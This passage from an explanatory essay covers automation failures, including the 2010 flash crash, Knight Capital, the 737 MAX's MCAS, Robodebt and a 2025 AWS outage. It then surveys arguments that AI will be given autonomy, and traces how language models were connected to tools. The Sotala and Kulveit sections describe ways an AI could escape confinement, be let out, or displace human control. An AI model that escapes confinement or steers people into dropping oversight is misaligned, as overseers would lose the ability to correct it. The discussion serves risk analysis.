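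A small calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that everyone else would trade in a minute, and suppose high-frequency traders resell each of the program's contracts *k* times. The volume in any minute is then *B* plus 0.09 × (1 + *k*) times the volume of the minute before. Without any resale, volume settles at about 1.1*B*. With five resales it settles at about 2.2*B*, so the program sells twice as fast although no new long-term buyer has arrived. With more than about ten, volume never settles and the program sells faster every minute. Real traders don't resell at a constant rate, but the example shows why the regulators warned that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", which is the ease of finding a buyer near the current price. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints that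 warning.

Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, said the E-mini price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second shortly before 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. An automatic safeguard in the exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, which gave people and programs time to enter new orders. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. Nobody at the investment firm stopped the program. The regulators' preliminary findings, as FOW reported them, describe a firm that sold and did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51, so it was still selling several minutes after the pause.

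Prices recovered the same afternoon, so the lasting losses fell on people whose orders went through at the worst moment. Some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had left placeholder offers at prices as low as a penny, and computers traded against them. CME Group asked regulators to abolish these placeholders.

CME Group also disputed the blame. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale a legitimate hedge and said the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. The second figure is weak evidence because the program's rule fixed its share at about 9 percent, whether the market was calm or in a panic. CME Group's better argument is that the market had been falling well before the order. The same program might have done little harm on a quiet day.

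The dispute resumed in 2015, when American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. CME Group (2015) responded that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which put a futures sale at the start of the crash. CME Group also had an interest in defending its own market. The joint report attributes much of the crash to the interaction between selling programs and trading programs, which seems the safest conclusion. The sale contributed, but it would not have done so much damage without a nervous market and many other computers trading.

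### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using in 2003. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automatic router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges at high speed. Customers got faster trades, and Knight could handle far more orders than people could have placed by hand. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

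In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. The failure had been nine years in the making:

1. Until 2003, Knight used a function named Power Peg. A counter told it to stop sending small orders once they added up to what the customer had asked for.
2. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.
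3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages and missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it that it had finished.

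SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors traded at prices that the error had distorted.

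People at Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the open, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

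Staff then tried to find the error while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for SMARS.

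Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to offer prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. AECL had responded similarly to the first Therac-25 injuries, by repairing whatever part it suspected.

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted a rule that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm and decided that it met the rule, but the reviewers mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its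 first enforcement action under the rule.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody at Knight wanted its router to do what it did. In the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers deliberately gave an automatic function more power, but the paperwork and safety checks did not reflect the change.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and fitted larger engines to an existing design. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

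As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS could also act repeatedly. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

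Boeing had already designed a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing and its customers stood to save money if MCAS attracted little attention. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator sessions, and Boeing had made this a design objective. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS at about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016. At 11:16, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies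 American aircraft, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew either.

The safety analysis also depended on how quickly a pilot would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in internal documents but did not tell the FAA about it. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, the same engineer raised questions about MCAS activating repeatedly. Reviewers decided at a meeting that neither problem required a new design,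 partly because pilots could use familiar procedures to regain control.

How much the FAA knew is still in dispute. Boeing maintains that it told regulators many times about MCAS's wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the expanded system in flight tests. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), on an investigation by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, says that FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. It adds that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA staff who flew with the new version were not the ones assessing its risk.

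By November 2016, the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing's formal risk assessment of MCAS reached the FAA only a few months before certification, which FAA managers called normal practice, according to The Nation's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA carried out its own first detailed analysis in January 2019. By then, passengers had been flying on the aircraft for more than a year and one of the planes had crashed.

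Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off. A faulty sensor had reported a dangerously high angle of attack, and MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than twenty times as the pilots fought it. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, 135 days after the first crash and after many other aviation authorities had already done so.

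Pilots could sometimes overcome the fault; the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight encountered it and landed safely. But pilots had to work out what was happening amid several alarms that seemed unrelated, and Boeing had not tested how they would respond to that combination.

The House staff harshly blame both Boeing and the FAA. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, is milder and says that both followed the established process. It still found that the FAA did not completely understand the safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. If that could happen while both followed the process, the process was inadequate for a function whose power could grow during development. The FAA accepted all fourteen of the audit's recommendations.

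### Robodebt

To save money, an Australian government department removed a human check from the recovery of welfare overpayments. The automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, began as a trial in 2015 and expanded the next year. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only their income for the year. When the two figures disagreed, staff used to investigate before claiming any money back, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. They could investigate about 20,000 cases a year. Under the new scheme, an automated system sent people letters requesting an explanation for the difference. If they did not supply evidence, the system divided their annual income evenly over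 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, about fifty times the old rate.

Averaging fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$6,500 of income she supposedly hid during the thirteen fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Staff with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once. Under the scheme, she had to find the payslips herself, sometimes for jobs she had left years before.

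The government expected to save more than a billion dollars. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned of the main problem in 2014, when they advised that using averages in this way did not fit the law. The Royal Commission found that the scheme went ahead without the legislative change it needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging, but the department did not challenge the rulings in court and continued to use the method in other cases.

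The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It later agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. The Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

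This rule would have produced wrong debts even if the computer had applied it perfectly. Investigating mismatches before sending debt notices had kept averaging from doing much harm, but this was the expensive step that the department wanted to cut. The remaining check was the recipient's reply, which worked worst for people who were ill, had moved house or did not keep old payslips.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

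Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its programs interfered with each other, and customers who depended on its data centres in Northern Virginia had problems for more than fourteen hours. This explanation comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), which is unusually detailed but is the company's account of its own failure.

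The programs maintained entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name into a numerical address. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, has hundreds of thousands of these entries. They need frequent changes as machines fail or AWS adds new ones, so updating them by hand would be impractical. One program, the Planner, plans where to send traffic. Three independent copies of another, the Enactor, carry out the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

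AWS describes the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to work through the addresses. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and finished quickly.
3. The first Enactor, which had made its check only at the start, reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
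4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the first had just put into effect.
5. The main address now had an empty entry. Deleting the active plan had also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another, so people had to repair it.

This was a race condition, like the fault behind the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. Each Enactor ran as programmed, and the clean-up would have been harmless if another copy hadn't been running late.

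The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes later and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m. By then, other automated systems had lost contact with the machines they managed. The one managing AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish contact with so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers did not get the system working again until 5:28 a.m., after slowing down new requests and restarting parts of it.

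A program that checks the health of network equipment then made the outage worse. AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so working machines failed the checks. The program kept taking equipment out of service and putting it back, which left some customers without enough capacity. Engineers solved this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m.

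AWS does not estimate the cost. Its customers could not start new servers for much of the night and morning, and call centres that used its software dropped calls or left callers in silence. For nearly three hours, a fault in another subsystem kept customers from opening a support case. AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the error and add protection against applying a wrong plan. A company that relies heavily on automation could therefore still withdraw some of it, at least for a time.

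### Speed, authority, scale and interaction

| Case | What defeated human checking | How long until it stopped | Main cost | How the problem arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Interaction | Five-second automatic pause, but the selling program ran for about 20 minutes | Brief market collapse and trades at absurd prices | A poor choice of program in a nervous market |
| Knight Capital | Speed | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Defect |
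| Boeing 737 MAX | Authority | 135 days from the first crash to the FAA's grounding | 346 passengers and crew killed | Gradual expansion |
| Robodebt | Scale | About four years | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Planned expansion |
| AWS outage | Interaction | Under three hours for the original fault, over fourteen for its effects | Not published | Defect |

The labels overlap. The flash crash was also very fast, and the AWS fault spread because so many services depended on one database. The labels are still useful because each kind of failure affects a different term in the formula for expected harm, *N × p × d*. Knight and the Australian department multiplied *N*, the number of actions nobody reviewed. Boeing raised *d*, the damage one wrong action could do. Interaction between programs affects *p*, the chance that an action goes wrong, because an action that is safe when one program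 runs alone may be dangerous when another runs beside it, which testing each program separately would not reveal.

Only the 737 MAX is a clear example of unplanned escalation. Boeing had reasons for each step. It first designed MCAS to make a small correction in rare conditions, then expanded it to make a larger one at lower speeds to solve a real handling problem. But the chief engineer who approved the redesign told House investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Different people at Boeing and the FAA knew about its power, its sensor and its effect on pilots, but hardly anyone considered all three together.

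Robodebt also expanded, but the government chose its scale and counted on the savings. People with something to gain deliberately removed a check, which is a different problem from a series of small grants that nobody adds up. The investment firm in the flash crash had given its program a single order, and the AWS fault was a programming error. Knight's failure was also a defect, but it partly resembles the case of the ferry firm's forgotten credential. Power Peg could still run nine years after anyone needed it because leaving it on the servers had caused no trouble.

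The faster systems were mostly stopped sooner. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second and ran for 45 minutes, while Robodebt, which sent letters by post, continued for years. Knight was losing its own money and wanted the trading to end as soon as it understood what was happening. The Australian department behind Robodebt was collecting money from other people, who each had to prove that they did not owe it.

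## 2012 to 2025: the argument that useful AI will be given autonomy

Knight Capital let its router trade unsupervised because no person could have sent orders at that speed. Less than three months before the router failed, Karnofsky (2012) had proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that powerful AI not be allowed to act unsupervised. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute had ignored the option of an AI that only gives advice. Over the next thirteen years, other writers argued that this restriction would not last, because people would find it worthwhile to let AI act.

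Most people who argued this were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. But their arguments are largely about the people who own and use the AI, so many of them apply equally to an agent that fixes software.

### An AI that only advises

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In his account, an AI program first calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data. A "tool AI" then summarises the calculation for its user, while an "agent AI" carries out the action. ("Tool" here means a whole system that only advises, not a function that an agent calls.) Programmers can separate calculation from action in nearly all software, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the action step even in a very intelligent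 program. People could then inspect the program's reasoning before acting on it, and it would have no aim of its own that might give it a reason to deceive them.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that some team would build an agent anyway, to gain power before its rivals. He replied that conventional wisdom considers it "extremely dangerous to empower a computer to act in the world" before one is very sure the computer is safe. He argued that anyone who ignored this would be acting out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures should be used to stop them.

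This reply concerns a single reckless decision. Elsewhere in the same essay, Karnofsky approves of a gentler process, in which people could give a tool AI more autonomy to collect data by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work. This is sensible, but it could also turn a system that only advises into one that acts, without anyone being greedy. A reader of *Tools want to become agents*, a short internet forum post, asked how to prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

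The post argues that a tool AI might recommend the change. If its owner asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. Another reader objected that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The objection is fair for route planners, but a firm that asks an AI how to release software faster might well be told to review less of the AI's work, and this could even be good advice.

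### Why agents might beat tools

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern. Its argument has two parts, one about economics and one about learning.

The economic half of the argument begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision. Speeding up the program can make each decision at most twice as fast.

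The law also implies that supervision takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose an agent works for nine minutes and a person then spends one minute approving the result, a tenth of the total. If a new model does the same work ten times faster, in 54 seconds, the one-minute approval takes up more than half the total and becomes the obvious step to cut, even though the approver is no slower than before.

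People who work with an AI may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because every game has a clear result, so players can find out whether the human helps. Few firms can measure whether the people who review an AI's work help, so they may remove reviewers who are still useful.

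Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants to arrive without having to follow directions. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure "will always be there".

Gwern considers the half about learning more important, because an AI that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the load at which a component fails, on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs roughly a thousand tests at random loads to find the point to within a thousandth, but only ten if it chooses each load to halve the remaining range. Gwern's larger-scale example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that were in none of the records, and went from professional to superhuman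 strength.

An agent can do whatever a tool AI can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only give advice. Gwern notes that this argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act.

The evidence for this second half is good, but much of it concerns actions that affect nothing outside the AI, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on or how long to compute. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board. These examples strongly support letting an AI experiment somewhere, but they give weaker support for letting it act on a company's live systems. A coding agent can learn a lot by running tests in a sandbox, but not about a fault like the one at the ferry firm, which occurred only with real bookings. When the sandbox differs from the real system in a way that matters, people who want the agent to learn have a reason to give it access to the real system.

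### How people come to hand over control

Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that confining, or "boxing", a dangerous AI can fail in several independent ways, and that blocking one leaves the others open. Many people had found the prospect of boxing reassuring. If there were five ways for it to fail, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The AI escapes in one of the routes Sotala describes, and people let it out in most of the others.

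Companies may give AI more autonomy for profit. They have always automated what they could, and one that keeps people in charge risks losing to a competitor that doesn't. Sotala expects this pressure to begin while AI is still limited to narrow tasks and to grow as it improves. Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala cites American plans to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

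Developers may also be confident that their AI is safe, in which case they won't confine it. When Sotala wrote, researchers used no confinement and connected many systems directly to the internet, which was reasonable because the systems were weak. But AI improves gradually, so there may be no particular moment when this stops being reasonable.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, suggested that containment would probably be inconvenient enough that many researchers "would be tempted to skip" it, especially since large systems run on clusters or in the cloud and are hard to cut off from the internet. People can feel this temptation without having a rival or a mistaken belief about the AI, as did the engineer at the ferry firm, who just didn't want to wake a colleague.

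Sotala also describes how desperation could lead people to give an AI autonomy. Someone who is dying, or a country losing a war, might rationally release an AI they know to be dangerous, because a small chance of rescue is better than none. Companies face a much milder version of this situation far more often, such as when their website goes down.

In the last route, a person remains formally in charge of an AI that nobody has released, but lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to question its advice. Officials who follow procedure escape blame when things go wrong, and following a computer with an excellent record would protect them even better. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala describes a corporate adviser that has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by contradicting it. This route is the most awkward for Karnofsky's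 proposal because the AI still only summarises, yet the employees carry out whatever it recommends.

Sotala also mentions that criminals, or people who think it wrong to confine an AI, could give one autonomy. Such people are unusual, but the other routes to autonomy require only ordinary people under pressure.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about competition into mathematics. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI:

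1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
4. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

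A large *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start at a safety level of 0.9, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01, and a win is worth 0.9, so it would gain 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an average loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although both teams regard a disaster as the worst possible outcome. In general, the safety level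 in this case is *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead over the other. That lead also averages one third. The formulas give these chances of disaster for other values:

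| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| More teams (*n* = 5) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The surprising result was that information does harm, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to gamble. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a larger field is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

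The percentages follow from numbers chosen for convenience, so they don't measure the actual risk. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that a single winner takes everything, and both assumptions are doubtful for ordinary companies. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world, and an agent that deletes its customers' files will indeed sell badly. Several companies can also sell coding agents at once. The conclusion that competitors can end up with fewer precautions than any of them wants still holds. Unlike anyone at the ferry firm, the teams in the model calculate the risk they are taking.

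### From a race to a slow handover

Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when somebody builds the AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also worry about competition between its users. They argue that when armed forces adopt AI, combat speeds up, and commanders who have less time to think have a reason to hand more decisions to AI. In a fictional example, officers insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop". They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they gradually give up human control. A false alarm then sets off automatic retaliation on both sides.

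A person can catch a warning system's mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong and did not pass on the warning. Faster weapons would leave less time for that kind of judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about business, where the result would be "a gradual slide into dependence". Their historical examples, including the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, show that competition can reduce safety, but not how often it does, because they picked cases that ended in disaster.

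Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need people's work. A state has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content if its revenue comes from taxing AI profits rather than their labour. As AI replaces human work, people lose the influence their work gave them, and with it some of their ability to defend their influence as voters and consumers.

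People could lose influence to AI even if no AI seeks power. Companies that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that give it up. Companies would also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which would make automation harder to reverse. People might even grow richer for a time while losing influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

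### What might hold people back

An established company has a lot to lose if an AI it has put in charge malfunctions, and may be liable for the damage. Sotala grants that this limits how far such companies will go, but expects startups to take the risk to catch up. Liability also restrains a company only when its lawyers and directors consider a decision, and those at the ferry firm never considered the credential.

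Sotala also cites Knight Capital as evidence that firms will accept large risks for enough profit. But as a commenter on *Tools want to become agents* observed, high-speed trading programs follow fairly simple instructions and are mostly just fast. Their owners trust them with a great deal of money for one narrow job, but haven't let them run the rest of the firm. The Future of Life Institute notes that the damage was confined to Knight, which is nearly right, although other investors did trade at distorted prices. Trading is therefore decent evidence that autonomy can stay within limits, at least where exchanges and regulators impose some of them. A general-purpose agent isn't confined to one narrow job, so its users have to set its limits.

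In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes change course. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Neither side measures how strong the opposing forces are. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and the Australian government abandoned Robodebt, so correction does happen, but in both cases it came after serious harm.

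Finally, AI that can replace people may be worth much more to the economy than AI that only assists them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extremes in a thousand simulations of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. AI only assists people in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" it can replace them, and more compute means more agents. Average annual growth is 1.8 percent with no AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, though a few extreme runs raise the last figure. The median advantage of Agent World over Tool World is 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make its economy about two thirds larger after twenty years.

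Assistive AI looks bad in these numbers partly because of how Sytsma built the model. In Tool World, AI tools speed up research but don't directly help a clerk or a nurse, and growth stays tied to the number of people. Agent World assumes that the safety problems are solved and that the change causes no disruption. The comparison therefore can't establish how profitable assistants would be.

Sytsma also calculates that choosing Tool World would be justified if the extra safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP over the whole period, which Sytsma calls a relatively modest threshold. A government choosing for an entire country might find that worthwhile, but a single firm would not, because it keeps the profit from its own agents while other people bear much of the risk.

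### Which predictions later data can test

Karnofsky's appeal to conventional wisdom has already fared badly. Anthropic made auto mode Claude Code's default for interactive sessions without guaranteeing that it is safe. Several of the other predictions are specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Useful data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users will prefer agents unless they are much worse than tools (Gwern) | The share of AI use that includes permission to act | Users keep to advice when good agents cost the same |
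| People check less as an AI builds up a good record (Sotala) | How closely new and experienced users supervise | Experienced users catch as many errors as new ones |
| Startups hand over more than established firms (Sotala) | Agents' permissions by size and age of firm | Established firms grant just as much |
| Researchers skip inconvenient containment (Krakovna) | The share of agent runs outside a sandbox | Most keep the sandbox even when it slows them down |
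| Firms with strict oversight fall behind (Kulveit and colleagues) | Growth of similar firms with different rules | Strict firms do as well or better |
| Labour's share of income shrinks (Kulveit and colleagues) | National accounts | The share stays level while AI takes over more work |

The race model is harder to test because nobody can measure enmity or *µ*. The claim that disempowerment would be permanent could be confirmed only when it was too late to act on it.

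Labour's share of income is the easiest figure to look up, but it is a poor measure of how closely people oversee AI. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, so a lasting fall would be notable. But it could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, or because of AI even while people still supervised every agent closely.

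## 2020 to 2025: language models are connected to tools

Early language models were close to Karnofsky's tool AI. OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside programmers could first use in June 2020, took in text and returned text, and a person decided what to do with the answer. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. A short program passed GPT-3's text to the computer as a command, with no change to the model, and anyone who could send the model a question could write one.

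The connection let GPT-3 do whatever its user could do by typing, but the model made too many mistakes for this to be more than an experiment. Over the next five years, developers turned the experiment into ordinary products. They gave models access in steps, several of which came with a limit that was later relaxed.

### From plugins to coding agents

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside companies such as travel agents and grocery services. Two of OpenAI's own plugins let it browse the web and run code. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a sandbox without internet access. Even so, the model could now look up recent events and calculate answers it used to guess. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published that December, lists among the benefits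 of agents that a model gives more accurate answers when it can revise its searches, and saves the user several steps when it can run and correct its own code.

A week after the plugins, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the model chose its own steps, searched the web, wrote files and ran code. AutoGPT mainly gave the model more run time. It asked for approval before each action unless the user switched on "continuous mode", which its documentation called potentially dangerous and advised against. It often repeated steps without making progress, so few people got much finished work from it in either mode.

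Until late 2024, a model could generally use only services that someone had written a connection for. In October 2024, Anthropic released "computer use", which sent its model Claude pictures of the screen and let it reply with mouse movements and keystrokes. Claude could then operate almost any program that a person could, including old ones that nobody would write a connection for. At first it completed about 15 percent of the tasks in a standard test on which people complete more than 70 percent. Anthropic advised developers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine with few privileges, since a model that works through the screen can click on anything its user can.

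A month later, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Connecting ten AI products to a hundred services can take up to 1,000 separate connections without a common format. With MCP, each product and each service needs only its own adapter, or 110 in total. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of tens of thousands of MCP servers, the adapters on the services' side. Many users could now add a tool by adding a line to a settings file, where before it had required programming.

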